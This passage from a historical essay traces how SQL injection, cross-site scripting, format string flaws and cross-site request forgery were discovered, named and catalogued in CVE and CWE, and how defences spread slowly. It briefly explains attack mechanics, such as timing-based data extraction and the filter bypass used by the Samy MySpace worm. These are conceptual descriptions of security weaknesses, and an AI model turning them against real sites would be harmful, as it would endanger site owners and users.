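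Detailed descriptions of SQL injection appeared soon after it was named. In January 2002 Chris Anley published what Litchfield considered the first in-depth paper on it. In June Anley showed how to steal data from a site that never displays the results of its queries. The attacker adds a command that makes the database wait five seconds if a particular bit of the data is 1, times the reply to learn the bit, and repeats this for every other bit. This was slow, but programs soon automated the work. Cesar Cerrudo released DataThief, which extracted data through injection, in August 2002, and a more automated tool followed in 2004. Defenders also had tools by then. Yao-Wen Huang and colleagues presented a scanner for both SQL injection and cross-site scripting in May 2003, and some commercial scanners probably came earlier.

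The name "SQL injection" describes the attack rather than the programmer's mistake, which may be why MITRE never fully adopted it. In its CWE entry for the weakness, MITRE lists the name as an alternate term and calls it "a common attack-oriented phrase".

### Rules before protection

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer group founded in 2001, published its first list of the ten most serious web application flaws in January 2003. It ranked cross-site scripting fourth and included SQL injection under "command injection flaws", which were sixth. The OWASP Top 10 had no legal force, but the payment card industry soon borrowed from it. The first version of the industry's data security standard, in December 2004, required companies that handled card numbers to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's and to prevent injection flaws and cross-site scripting. The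 card companies enforced the standard by contract.

A binding rule covered SQL injection within six years, while a large share of websites were still vulnerable. In tests for clients in 2003 and 2004, Litchfield's company found the flaw in six out of ten new applications that used a database. Companies that pay for a security test are not a random sample, and the paper does not give the number of applications. Even so, these applications were written four or five years after the Phrack article.

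The card standard also had a loophole. From June 2008, it required companies to protect public web applications either by reviewing them for vulnerabilities or by installing a web application firewall, which tries to recognize and block attacks. A company could install the firewall without fixing any of the queries that joined user input to SQL code.

Mass exploitation of SQL injection began in 2008. Microsoft's *SQL Injection Attack* (2008) attributed the increase in attacks to a malicious tool that used search engines to find vulnerable sites, and to bots that attacked them. The attackers exploited flaws in the sites' own code, not in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's *Giving SQL Injection the Respect it Deserves* describes an attack generic enough to work on many different databases, so the attackers did not have to know how each one was organized. The attack altered the sites' pages so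 that they tried to infect visitors' computers.

IBM's security researchers saw 5,000 SQL injection attacks a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009, according to eWeek (2009). Those figures depend on which networks IBM was monitoring, but a 120-fold rise is too large to come only from a change in measurement. Tom Cross, who managed the research, thought criminals had only recently worked out how to make money from the flaw on a large scale. Attackers also used SQL injection in the breach of Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that auditors had certified under the payment card industry's security standard.

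### Why an early fix spread slowly

Developers could have prevented almost all of this with a technique that existed before the flaw was publicly known. Horner and Hyslip, in *SQL Injection*, note that the countermeasures are relatively simple compared with those for viruses and other malware. Lack of knowledge partly explains the delay, but it is probably not the main reason, because good instructions were available from the start.

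The unsafe method, building queries by joining strings, was easier to learn. Beginners are taught to join strings early, and a query built this way works in every test that doesn't include malicious input. PHP, the language of many small websites, originally had no support for parameters in its functions for the popular MySQL database, and programmers had to wait until version 5, in 2004, for a standard alternative. Tutorials that used the old functions stayed online for many years. A commenter on Slashdot's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away* (2015) searched for a beginner's guide to PHP and MySQL and found that all but the first result taught vulnerable code.

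Another commenter, who hired programmers, asked candidates to correct a short piece of PHP. The code used the function for prepared queries, but it had already joined the visitor's input to the query, so it was still open to SQL injection. About half of the experienced candidates found the right answer, and a quarter did not understand the question. These accounts are anonymous recollections, but the example shows how a programmer can use the recommended function without understanding its purpose.

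Partial defenses also made code look safe. For years PHP automatically escaped quotation marks in visitors' input, and ColdFusion doubled them, so programmers who thought of SQL injection as a problem with quotation marks had reason to believe it had already been solved. According to Litchfield's slides, attackers responded to these defenses by looking for queries with numbers in them, the same gap that Forristal had found in IDC files in 1998.

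Some companies underestimated SQL injection. A large database vendor told Litchfield that it considered SQL injection a low risk and worried much more about overflows in its own product. He replied that an outside attacker would need to get past the firewall to exploit such an overflow, and that SQL injection was an easy way to do that. An attacker who could already read the whole database would also have little use for the overflow. The vendor later raised its risk rating for SQL injection.

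Old code was another obstacle. iSEC Partners' *Hunting SQL Injection Bugs* warned that finding every flaw by hand was very slow for all but the smallest applications, and recommended tools, including two free ones from Microsoft. SC Magazine's *Why do SQL injection attacks continue to succeed?* asked why an industry that had repaired its old programs for the year 2000 could not do the same for SQL injection. One difference is that the date problem had a deadline and would have broken the owner's own systems. A site open to SQL injection works normally until someone attacks it, and the stolen data often belongs to people other than those who would have paid for the repair.

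The best explanation is that nobody who could have made the safe method the default had a strong reason to do so before 2008. Database vendors blamed developers, and developers, Cross told eWeek, cared most about how well their applications worked for users. Much of the later improvement came from frameworks, ready-made collections of code on which developers build their sites. Django, released in 2005, writes most database queries for the programmer and passes values as parameters. This protects programmers who have never heard of SQL injection, but only while they use the framework's methods. Programmers can still build queries by joining strings in any common language, so SQL injection has only partly reached the sixth milestone, a fix that is on by default.

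SQL injection continued to cause large breaches. In 2015 attackers took the personal details of at least 150,000 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. One suspect had used a vulnerability discovered two years before he was born, according to a history by Joseph Cox that Durusau (2015) quotes in *The History of SQL Injection…*. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations. CISA and the FBI responded on 25 March 2024 with an alert urging the heads of software companies to order a review of their code for SQL injection. They recommended parameterized queries, essentially Forristal's advice of 25 years earlier. The alert was not binding, nor was the agencies' later one on buffer overflows.

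### The naming of cross-site scripting

Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting*, a set of questions and answers for customers, explains the flaw with a search for "banana". If the site has nothing on the subject, it returns a page saying that it could not find "banana", which puts the visitor's word into the site's own page. If the visitor types a short JavaScript program instead, a carelessly written site will repeat that too, and the browser will run it as part of the page.

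An attacker can put the code in a link and persuade someone else to click on it. The victim's browser then runs the code as if it were the site's own. The code can read or change the page, or copy the cookie that keeps the victim logged in. In another form, now called *stored* cross-site scripting, the attacker leaves the code in a message or profile on the site, and it runs in the browser of everyone who views that page.

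The stored form of cross-site scripting is older than the name. Jeff Robertson, a security manager at a company that provided online banking, recalled in *myspace hack* (2005) that it was a problem on web forums as early as about 1996. He thought it had no name then. Grossman (2006), in *The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, also places the beginnings of cross-site scripting in the mid-1990s, when JavaScript arrived. Both accounts are memories from a decade later, so 1996 is only an approximate starting date.

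On 16 January 2000, a small group of Microsoft security engineers who had been researching the attack for about a month considered six names for it, including "Unauthorized Site Scripting", "Synthesized Scripting" and "Fraudulent Scripting". Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) records that they agreed on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day. On 2 February, CERT/CC and four US government bodies published an advisory on the problem, and Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000) described it as "a new class of security attack" that affected every web server and browser on the market.

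Readers of BugTraq disagreed about how new and how serious cross-site scripting was. Shockro (2000), who forwarded *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02* to the list, could see how such scripts might be annoying but asked whether they could do any real harm. In a message that Slemko (2000) quotes in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, Tim Hollebeek said the problem was not new. He wrote that experts and hackers had known about it for a long time, but most web developers paid too little attention. He also rejected the idea that nobody had exploited it, and gave Microsoft's Hotmail as an example. CERT/CC had written only that it had received no reports of malicious use.

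The advisory helps explain the disagreement. CERT/CC noted that discussion sites had "long guarded against" scripts that one user leaves for another. The less familiar danger was a link that made visitors send malicious code to themselves, which developers had assumed they had no reason to do. Microsoft's engineers used "cross-site scripting" only for attacks through links, and the term later expanded to include the older form. The lag between description and name is therefore about four years for the whole modern class and about a month for the part the engineers were studying.

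### From the advisory to the Samy worm

CERT/CC could offer users little beyond advice to turn off scripting in their browsers, which broke many sites, or to avoid what the advisory called "promiscuous browsing". Web developers had to fix the problem itself. The advisory told them to decide which characters to allow and to check them when the page was produced. CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers* gave them separate guidance.

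Microsoft explained to its customers why it could not fix cross-site scripting by releasing a patch. A server cannot identify everything that a visitor's browser will treat as script, and a browser cannot distinguish the site's own scripts from an attacker's. Only the developer knows what each piece of input is supposed to contain. As with SQL injection, the companies with the most widely used software had a sound technical reason for leaving the repair to individual developers.

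The same document answered "No" to the question of whether an attack could spread between visitors to one website. That is broadly true of malicious links, but on 4 October 2005 Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old programmer, showed that it was false for malicious code stored on the site. MySpace, then a very popular social network, let members decorate their profiles with HTML but removed obvious scripts. Kamkar found that some browsers would run JavaScript hidden in a page's styling instructions, and that splitting the word "javascript" across two lines got it past the filter. Anyone who viewed his profile while logged in automatically sent him a friend request and copied the code to their own profile, so it spread to their visitors too. Within about 20 hours more than a million people had sent the request, and MySpace had to go offline to remove the worm.

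The worm did little other damage, but it could just as easily have read private messages. Like the filter in phf, MySpace's filter relied on an incomplete list of forbidden input.

### Automatic escaping and Content Security Policy

A better defence is *escaping*, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for displaying them. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` instead of treating it as the start of a tag. The technique is as old as HTML, but developers who had to remember to escape every piece of text would eventually miss one.

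Web frameworks began to escape text automatically, so developers no longer had to remember to do it. In January 2008 the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to SafeErb, an add-on for the framework Ruby on Rails that stopped with an error if a developer tried to display text that nobody had marked as safe. Django turned on automatic escaping by default in version 1.0 that September, and Rails did the same in version 3, in August 2010. These defaults came eight to ten years after cross-site scripting got its name, and at least 12 years after the problem first appeared on forums.

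Automatic escaping also gives incomplete protection against cross-site scripting. Text that is safe in the middle of a paragraph may be dangerous inside a link or a script, where different characters have special meanings, and developers can switch escaping off to display formatted text. A website security tester writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center found that frameworks could often block both SQL injection and cross-site scripting automatically, but warned developers not to rely on this because their application might run on a server with a different or badly configured version of the framework.

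Content Security Policy, which Firefox introduced in 2011 and other browsers adopted, deals with the difficulty that Microsoft had described in 2000. The site sends the browser a list of the scripts it intends to run, or labels each of them with a random code that an attacker cannot guess. The browser refuses to run any other script. But each site has to write its own policy, and many wrote poor ones. Researchers at Google reported in 2016 that attackers could easily get around about 95% of the distinct policies they had collected, often because the sites had allowed scripts written directly into the page, which the policy was meant to control.

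### Christey's counts

Steve Christey of MITRE published the best early figures on how common these classes were. In *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), he counted 16,192 CVE entries for flaws first reported in 2001 or later. MITRE's analysts had assigned each entry a type, such as "buffer overflow", if the report contained enough detail. The figures for 2006 are incomplete and match those in a first draft, *Vulnerability Type Distribution in CVE*, which he circulated on 14 September 2006.

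| Year | All entries | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection | Buffer overflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,434 | 32 (2.2%) | 6 (0.4%) | 279 (19.5%) |
| 2002 | 2,138 | 187 (8.7%) | 38 (1.8%) | 433 (20.3%) |
| 2003 | 1,173 | 88 (7.5%) | 35 (3.0%) | 264 (22.5%) |
| 2004 | 2,534 | 276 (10.9%) | 140 (5.5%) | 391 (15.4%) |
| 2005 | 4,538 | 725 (16.0%) | 584 (12.9%) | 445 (9.8%) |
| 2006 (part) | 4,375 | 939 (21.5%) | 613 (14.0%) | 344 (7.9%) |

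Cross-site scripting and SQL injection each overtook buffer overflows in 2005. Their combined total had already exceeded that of overflows in 2004, by 416 to 391. Overflows were more numerous in 2005 than in any earlier year in the table, but website flaws grew much faster.

Christey thought this growth had a lot to do with who was looking for flaws. A beginner could test for SQL injection by typing a single quotation mark, and the web was full of free programs written by inexperienced authors, some of which had hardly any users. He called these programs "fish-in-a-barrel" applications. When he counted only flaws in operating system makers' advisories, a rough way to restrict the data to more important software, buffer overflows were still the most common type every year. They made up 20% of those 4,418 entries, compared with 3.4% for cross-site scripting and 0.8% for SQL injection.

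The early figures for the newer classes are probably too low. Nearly a third of all entries had no specific type, because the report was too vague, no type fitted, or nobody had assigned one. When MITRE added a new type, its analysts often searched old descriptions for keywords. Christey warned that this missed some of the earliest reports, which were written before people had agreed on a name for the flaw. The name "SQL injection" was only a few months old at the start of 2001, so part of the rise from that year's six entries may reflect the spread of the name.

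CVE also covers only software that its makers distribute to others. A flaw in a website's custom code does not get an entry, although attackers exploited this kind of flaw on a large scale in 2008.

### Where the two classes rank now

The same limitation affects current rankings. MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which combines the number of recent CVE records with their severity, ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. OWASP's 2025 list ranks injection fifth, down from third in 2021 and first in 2017. OWASP has not ranked the two classes separately since 2021, when it made cross-site scripting part of injection.

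By contrast, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre writes that attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites. He gives no figures, but he may well be right, because MITRE's list does not measure how many websites are vulnerable. A flaw in an add-on with 50 users adds as many records to the list as a flaw in a product with millions. Many recent records concern small add-ons for the publishing system WordPress, so the "fish-in-a-barrel" problem that Christey described in 2006 probably still inflates the totals for both classes.

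OWASP's ranking fits David C's account better. It relies heavily on tests of real applications, including custom ones, and OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. Most likely, SQL injection has become uncommon in professionally built websites but remains common in small or old products. The remaining flaws can still do great harm, as the one in MOVEit did in 2023. This conclusion doesn't apply to cross-site scripting, which OWASP still describes as frequent, though usually less damaging.

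## How the shared catalogues were built, 1976 to 2008

Steve Christey could count vulnerabilities by type in 2006 because MITRE had given thousands of them common names and sorted most of them into categories. Researchers had been classifying security flaws since the 1970s, but the security industry had not adopted their schemes. In 1999 MITRE introduced a simpler system, the CVE list, which gave each vulnerability a name and a short description and left classification for later. Its analysts then used the listed cases to identify the mistakes behind them. This work led to CWE, which reached version 1.0 in September 2008.

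### Classification before CVE

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's research agency funded RISOS, a project that studied security flaws in operating systems. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) examined three systems and sorted their flaws into seven categories. One covered systems that do not fully check the values a program passes to them. Another covered checks made too early, which let a user change a value after the system has approved it.

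They used an example to explain why general categories might be useful. A program starts reading from a tape and ends before the read finishes. The operating system keeps the program's memory reserved because data is still on its way. When the data arrives, one part of the system clears the request but leaves the memory reserved, and nobody can use it until someone restarts the machine. The trick worked on computers from several manufacturers, so a list of common mistakes might help people examine an unfamiliar system.

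The report left out many details so that it would not increase the number of people who knew enough to break into a system. Its publisher, the National Bureau of Standards, nevertheless hoped it would make the same flaws less likely to recur in other systems.

Protection Analysis, a project at the University of Southern California, aimed to make the search for flaws more systematic. *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, by Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek, proposed writing formal descriptions of known types of error, called patterns, and using them to search other systems. The project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and eventually sorted them into four broad categories. But *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, by Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), reports that the searches proved hard to automate. The project never published its database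 of errors, which no longer exists.

Landwehr and colleagues collected 50 flaws that were already public and recorded how and when each one got into the system and where in the system it was. By their count, 22 of the flaws arose during specification and design and 15 during the writing of the source code. They warned that the 50 flaws were not a representative sample.

In *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults*, Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996) complained that earlier schemes had no clear rules for choosing a category, so the same flaw could end up in more than one. They wrote yes-or-no questions to determine each flaw's category. For example, if a fixed-size data structure had overflowed, the flaw was a "boundary condition error". They also built a prototype database around their categories.

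The questions did not remove the ambiguity, as one of the paper's own examples shows. SunOS, a version of Unix, kept a list of the computers allowed to use a machine's files. If an entry was longer than 256 characters, a buffer overflowed and any computer could use the files. Under the paper's questions, this flaw is a boundary condition error, but it is also an "origin validation error" because the system accepted a request from an unauthorized computer. In the same month, Bishop and Bailey (1996) found in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* that two flaws each fitted several categories in RISOS, in Protection Analysis and in Aslam's scheme.

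The industry probably had stronger reasons than ambiguity to ignore these schemes. By the late 1990s companies were selling scanners that tested for hundreds of particular flaws, and a customer with two scanners needed to know whether both had found the same one. Categories like "boundary condition error" were too broad for that. The schemes also concentrated on operating systems, and few of the cases behind them had been published. Landwehr and colleagues had observed that every taxonomy contains a theory of the things it sorts. Companies with different products had different theories and little reason to give them up.

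### Names before a taxonomy

MITRE had this problem as a customer, because it protected its network with several companies' scanners and intrusion detectors and wanted to combine their results in one database. In their paper of January 1999, Mann and Christey described a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One company called it "nfs-guess" and another "NFS file handle guessing check", while CERT/CC had covered it in an advisory named after two software patches. The number of NFS flaws was also unclear, since four sources had 4, 6, 13 and 20 entries on NFS.

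Matching n databases directly with one another means maintaining n(n − 1)/2 tables of equivalent entries. Matching each one only with a common list takes n tables, so ten databases need 10 tables instead of 45. The common list can lose precision, because two databases may share a distinction that it lacks. Mann and Christey thought this was acceptable, since in practice nobody was maintaining the direct tables.

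They argued that the list could not wait for a good taxonomy, and used chemistry as a precedent. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table appeared in 1869. Chemists worked with simple lists of names in the meantime, and the discussion those lists made possible may have helped Mendeleev find the underlying order. They also used an example from zoology to suggest that early mistakes would do little harm. Zoologists once classified the grizzly, the Kodiak bear and the California golden bear as separate species, and later merged them into one.

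The comparison has limits, some of which Mann and Christey pointed out. Nobody owns the names of the elements, but security companies had commercial reasons to guard their lists, and the most complete lists were under copyright. Mann and Christey therefore thought the common list might need a single neutral authority to settle disputes. Chemists had only a few dozen elements to name, while new vulnerabilities appear all the time.

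Each entry would have only a name and a description, to avoid arguments. Mann and Christey doubted that the industry could agree even on how to record which operating systems a flaw affected. Their sample list included what appears to be the SunOS flaw from Aslam's paper, named "CE4" and described as "NFS export list > 256 char". They matched it with one scanner's check and an entry in another company's database without having to decide what kind of error it was.

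### The launch of CVE

Mann and Christey presented the idea at a workshop at Purdue University that month. Eugene Spafford, who had analysed the Morris worm and worked on Aslam's scheme, opened the meeting by urging the industry to agree on names for vulnerabilities, as antivirus companies did for viruses. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) describes how MITRE then compiled a draft from scanners, an intrusion detector, an existing database and a well-known hacker site. The draft had 663 entries by 28 April.

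An editorial board first met on 9 May 1999, at a conference in Baltimore, to check the draft. The board started with 19 members, according to MITRE, and had 23 by September. They included Spafford, Matt Bishop, Adam Shostack and Elias Levy, who had written the 1996 guide to buffer overflows under the name Aleph One. Other members came from the companies whose products would have to use the list.

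A proposed entry received a provisional number that began with "CAN", for candidate, so that people could refer to the flaw while the board discussed it. Board members voted, and Christey, the moderator, announced an interim decision. Members then had a few days to object before he made it final.

The board could not agree on what a vulnerability was. Many organizations saw nothing wrong with running finger, the service that the Morris worm had attacked, while others considered it a serious breach of their security policy because it gave away information about users. The board called such cases "exposures", meaning conditions that are not vulnerabilities but could help an attacker. The E in CVE, which had stood for "enumeration" in January, now stood for "exposures".

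The public list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, just under half the number in the draft. MITRE had already used the draft to compare security products, which had previously been very difficult. One tool covered 30% of the entries and another 41%, while CERT/CC's advisories covered 14%. The figures probably overstate the tools' coverage, because MITRE had compiled the draft partly from what scanners could detect.

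Security companies were polite but cautious about CVE. Marcus Ranum of Network Flight Recorder, which made an intrusion detector, wrote on a mailing list that his team would probably not rewrite its alerts to use CVE unless demand was huge, because more than 500 of them had no CVE entry. He expected other vendors to "wait and see". Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, agreed that CVE was a good start but said his company, Internet Security Systems, would not soon replace its own database. CVE did not record operating systems or let customers pick out, for example, all the high-risk flaws in file-transfer programs. Both companies had employees on the CVE board.

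These objections were accurate, but MITRE had left out the missing features on purpose. Doty also saw the advantage of a common label and said his company was already making its scanner searchable by CVE name. By December 2000, according to MITRE, 29 organizations had declared 43 products compatible with CVE. NIST recommended CVE to federal agencies in 2002, and in 2004 the US military's information systems agency began to require it in certain security products. NVD later added much of the information that Ranum and Doty had found missing.

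### From cases to weaknesses

The categories MITRE's analysts used for CVE entries were too rough for tools that check source code for security flaws, which were new in the early 2000s. Two products advertised as finding buffer overflows might look for quite different mistakes.

*The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, November 2005) explained who would benefit from a shared catalogue of mistakes. Toolmakers could state exactly what their products detected, and buyers could check those claims and write them into contracts. The US Department of Homeland Security, where Jarzombek worked, paid for the project. NIST was developing ways to test code-analysis tools and needed a common list of flaws for them to find, and the Defense Department had a similar project.

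Christey had been posting a checklist of vulnerability types to mailing lists since 2002. He expanded it into PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which he presented at a NIST workshop in August 2005. It organized about 1,500 CVE entries under some 300 types of weakness, in 28 groups. One group covered characters with special meanings in particular technologies. Its 17 types included SQL injection, command injection and many varieties of cross-site scripting, such as scripts in error pages and in image tags.

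*PLOVER* (Christey, 2006) started from reported cases, whereas some earlier schemes had started from theory. Christey warned that the document might contain errors and that nobody had closely checked it or compared it with past work, and he included sections for examples he could not easily place. He called the types WIFFs, for "weaknesses, idiosyncrasies, faults and flaws", rather than "vulnerabilities", a word people used for bugs, attacks and risks alike. CWE was originally short for "Common WIFF Enumeration".

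MITRE merged PLOVER with two other lists to create CWE, a catalogue for the whole industry. CLASP, a method by the company Secure Software for bringing security into the early stages of software development, supplied more than 90 concepts. Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a classification by researchers connected with Fortify, which made a code-analysis tool, supplied more than 110. Martin, Barnum and Christey report in *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* that the first draft of CWE drew on these three lists and 13 other public sources, and had almost 500 weaknesses. The three lists alone had about 500 concepts, so the sources must have overlapped considerably.

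More than 40 organizations took part, including Microsoft, Oracle and the National Security Agency. Sixteen of them, mostly toolmakers, agreed to share private descriptions of weaknesses they knew about. Their contracts with MITRE kept each contribution confidential but allowed MITRE to publish the merged result. The fifth draft, in December 2006, had more than 600 entries, including the groupings. MITRE's *Sources* also lists RISOS, Protection Analysis, Landwehr's taxonomy and Aslam's among the works that helped build the catalogue, so the early research eventually reached practitioners.

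Because PLOVER was built from cases, it could include only the kinds of mistake that someone had already reported in a product with CVE entries. The other lists and the toolmakers' contributions filled some of the gaps, but they too came largely from people who already knew what they were looking for.

### How a new entry is made

CWE now has more than 900 weaknesses. Anyone can propose an addition by filling in a short web form with a description, related weaknesses and references. MITRE's *CWE Content Development Repository* divides the work that follows into four stages:

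1. Initial submission. MITRE's CWE team works with the proposer to make the suggestion clear and decides whether it belongs in the catalogue.
2. Detailed submission. If the team approves, the proposer supplies full details on a longer form. The team checks each field and asks for corrections where necessary.
3. Content generation. The team writes the new entry and makes any changes that it requires to existing ones.
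4. Publication. The entry appears in the next version of CWE.

Outside partners can follow and comment on proposals in an online repository, but must ask MITRE for access. Some entries begin as joint work between companies. SoS-VO's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs* describes entries for processor weaknesses that came from a collaboration between Intel, AMD, Arm and two smaller firms.

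A proposal can stall if the new entry doesn't fit the existing structure, because the team might have to create, move or retire several others. MITRE also warns that a proposal may need original research or highly specialized knowledge, especially if the weakness is newly discovered. Proposals for a new class of vulnerability are therefore more likely to be delayed than those for another variety of a familiar one.

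The team also has to decide how general the entry should be. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* defines the four levels, from pillar to variant, by how much an entry specifies about the program's behaviour, the technology and the resource involved. For cross-site scripting, one path through the levels looks like this:

| Level | Entry | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707 | Failing to neutralize or check data properly |
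| Class | CWE-74 | Injection |
| Base | CWE-79 | Cross-site scripting |
| Variant | CWE-81 | Cross-site scripting in an error page |

A pillar is too broad to show a programmer what to fix, while a variant may apply to only one situation. Bases are usually the most useful for describing a class of vulnerability because they are specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent the mistake. MITRE can move entries between levels, as it did with 22 of them in version 4.11, released in 2023.

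### What an entry changes

Numbering a weakness lets organizations that have never dealt with each other refer to it in the same way. A toolmaker can list the CWE entries its product detects. MITRE planned a programme in which toolmakers would also publish test results, and NIST arranged its test programs by CWE entry. Some contain a known weakness and others contain similar but correct code, so a tester can count both the flaws a tool misses and its false alarms.

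NVD's weakness labels, training materials and purchasing requirements use CWE numbers. For example, the 2010 version of the payment card industry's security standard mentioned OWASP's guide and the CWE Top 25, a ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, as sources of good practice.

A catalogue entry makes a weakness easier to discuss, test for and write into a contract, but developers still have to fix the code. SQL injection had been in CWE for about two years when attackers began exploiting it on a mass scale in 2008.

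### Criticisms of the catalogues

CWE's entries overlap. A flaw that lets an attacker put a script in an error page matches all four entries in the table above. The overlap is partly deliberate, since a manager and a toolmaker need different amounts of detail. MITRE also publishes several arrangements of the same entries, including one for developers and another for researchers. In 1996, Bishop and Bailey wanted a single correct place for each flaw, which they thought would let people count the known examples of each class and decide where to concentrate their efforts. CWE does not provide this, so its counts depend on which entries analysts chose.

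Analysts do not choose CWE entries consistently. One may label a flaw with a broad class and another with a precise variant, so a weakness can seem to become more common when only the labelling has changed. MITRE's *CVE CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips* advises analysts to use a class only if no base or variant fits. MITRE has also revised the usage notes for hundreds of entries and created a simplified selection for labelling published vulnerabilities. A working group is studying how to improve CWE's own structure, so MITRE evidently does not think the analysts are the only cause. These measures may improve new records, but comparisons with older ones will remain unreliable unless someone relabels them.

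A different criticism is that both catalogues depend on one contractor, MITRE, and one main sponsor, the US Department of Homeland Security, now through its cybersecurity agency CISA. If the sponsor's priorities or budget changed, companies and governments around the world could lose a service they rely on. CVE's funding nearly lapsed in April 2025. Mann and Christey gave the best defence of the arrangement in 1999. Competing companies were unlikely to accept a list that one of them controlled, and MITRE, a non-profit with no scanner to sell, was a plausible neutral party. The CVE list was also free to copy from the start, so others could preserve the existing entries if MITRE stopped work.

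CVE has since become less centralized. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022), MITRE alone issued identifiers and created entries until 2016, when the board agreed to share the work with CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are software companies. This reduced CVE's dependence on MITRE's staff but not on MITRE's government contract. CWE is still more centralized, because outsiders can propose and discuss entries but MITRE's team decides which ones to publish.

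## Other classes, and how the delays compare

Default protection against buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting took at least a decade to arrive in each case, and for SQL injection it is still only partial. Three histories are too few to show why it took so long, so this section adds five smaller classes, first described between 1999 and 2018. They include cases in which the steps came in a different order, and in one of them the fixes were ready before the public had heard of the problem.

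### Format strings

C programs print text with functions such as `printf`, whose first argument is a template. In `printf("%s", name)`, the template `%s` stands for the text in the next argument. Many programmers shortened this to `printf(name)`, which works until the name contains a percent sign. The function then reads whatever comes next on the stack in place of the missing arguments. The `%n` directive also writes to memory, storing the number of characters printed so far at an address taken from the arguments. An attacker who controls the template can use `%n` to take over the program.

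Tymm Twillman found such a flaw in ProFTPD, a file-transfer server. Twillman (1999) posted a fix to BugTraq on 17 September, in *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch*, and promised to publish an exploit once readers had had time to install the fix. The exploit followed three days later, in *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*. Very little happened for nine months. Cowan, Barringer and colleagues report in *FormatGuard* that a few other people wrote exploits but did not release them immediately.

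On 22 June 2000 somebody posted an attack on wu-ftpd, a much more widely used server, and exploits for other common programs soon appeared on security mailing lists. CERT/CC's *Two Input Validation Problems In FTPD* (2000) came out on 7 July, still under a vague, older heading. On the same day Alan DeKok released PScan, which searched C source code for the mistake. In September *Format strings* (2000), a message to BugTraq, described how searching source code for "syslog", the name of a logging function, had turned up several serious bugs in one evening.

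Format string flaws probably became familiar so fast partly because they were easy to detect. Scut (2001), in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, considered them easy to spot, while buffer overflows were sometimes very difficult. Christey later noticed that advisories from closed-source companies outside the Unix world seemed not to have mentioned any format string flaws since 2003. One of his explanations was that a crude text search could find the flaws in source code, while few researchers took compiled programs apart.

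Compiler warnings came next. On 7 December 2000 Joseph Myers (2000), in *Patch for format checking security warnings*, proposed a GCC option that would flag calls like `printf(name)`. Four earlier versions, the first from September, had not been reviewed. GCC 3.0 was released on 18 June 2001 (GCC, 2001), 21 months after Twillman's first message, and its feature list includes help in auditing for format string bugs. But developers had to turn on the warning separately, because even the option called "all" left it out.

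Protecting programs without requiring developers to opt in was harder. Cowan and colleagues considered removing `%n`, but real programs used it and the C standard required it. Requiring fixed templates would have broken programs that load translated messages. FormatGuard instead counted the arguments and stopped the program if the template needed more than the call supplied. It defeated six of eight real attacks. One of the two it missed was against wu-ftpd, which used its own versions of the printing functions. FormatGuard slowed a program that printed heavily by only 1.3%, but about 70 of the roughly 500 packages in the researchers' version of Linux needed changes before they would compile with it. StackGuard, the canary defence against overflows, had required changes to two packages.

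Microsoft's *Whatever Happened to sprintf(…, "%n",…)?* (2006) reports that Visual Studio 2005 took the blunter step of disabling `%n` by default, and that Microsoft found very few programmers used `%n`. The Linux distribution Ubuntu turned on the GCC warning in version 8.10 (October 2008). While that version was being prepared, Cook's *Please check build logs for format security warnings* (2008) reported that somebody had already overlooked a warning about a program that turned out to be vulnerable. Ubuntu Wiki's *CompilerFlags* records that from version 13.04 (April 2013), the warning became an error that stops the program from compiling.

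### Cross-site request forgery

A browser that is logged in to a website attaches the login cookie to its requests to that site, and traditionally did so even when a page on another site had triggered the request. An attacker can therefore publish a page with an "image" whose address is a command to the victim's bank. When a logged-in victim opens the page, the browser sends the command with the login cookie, and the bank carries it out. This attack, called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), doesn't require the attacker to run any code on the bank's site.

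CGISecurity (2008) traces the idea behind cross-site request forgery to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about "confused deputies", programs tricked into misusing their authority, and the first web example to a 2000 BugTraq message about the publishing system Zope. Peter Watkins named the problem and described it in general terms on 15 June 2001. His *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Peter W, 2001) explained that web applications checked who was making a request but not whether that person intended it. None of the classes he had attended on expensive, highly regarded development frameworks taught how to avoid the problem.

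The same message contained the fix that most sites eventually adopted. The page with the genuine form includes a secret, one-time code, and the server rejects any request without it. An attacker can forge everything in the request except the code. Peter W also suggested that most sites could check the Referer header, which identifies the page a request came from. He insisted that each vulnerable application would need its own fix.

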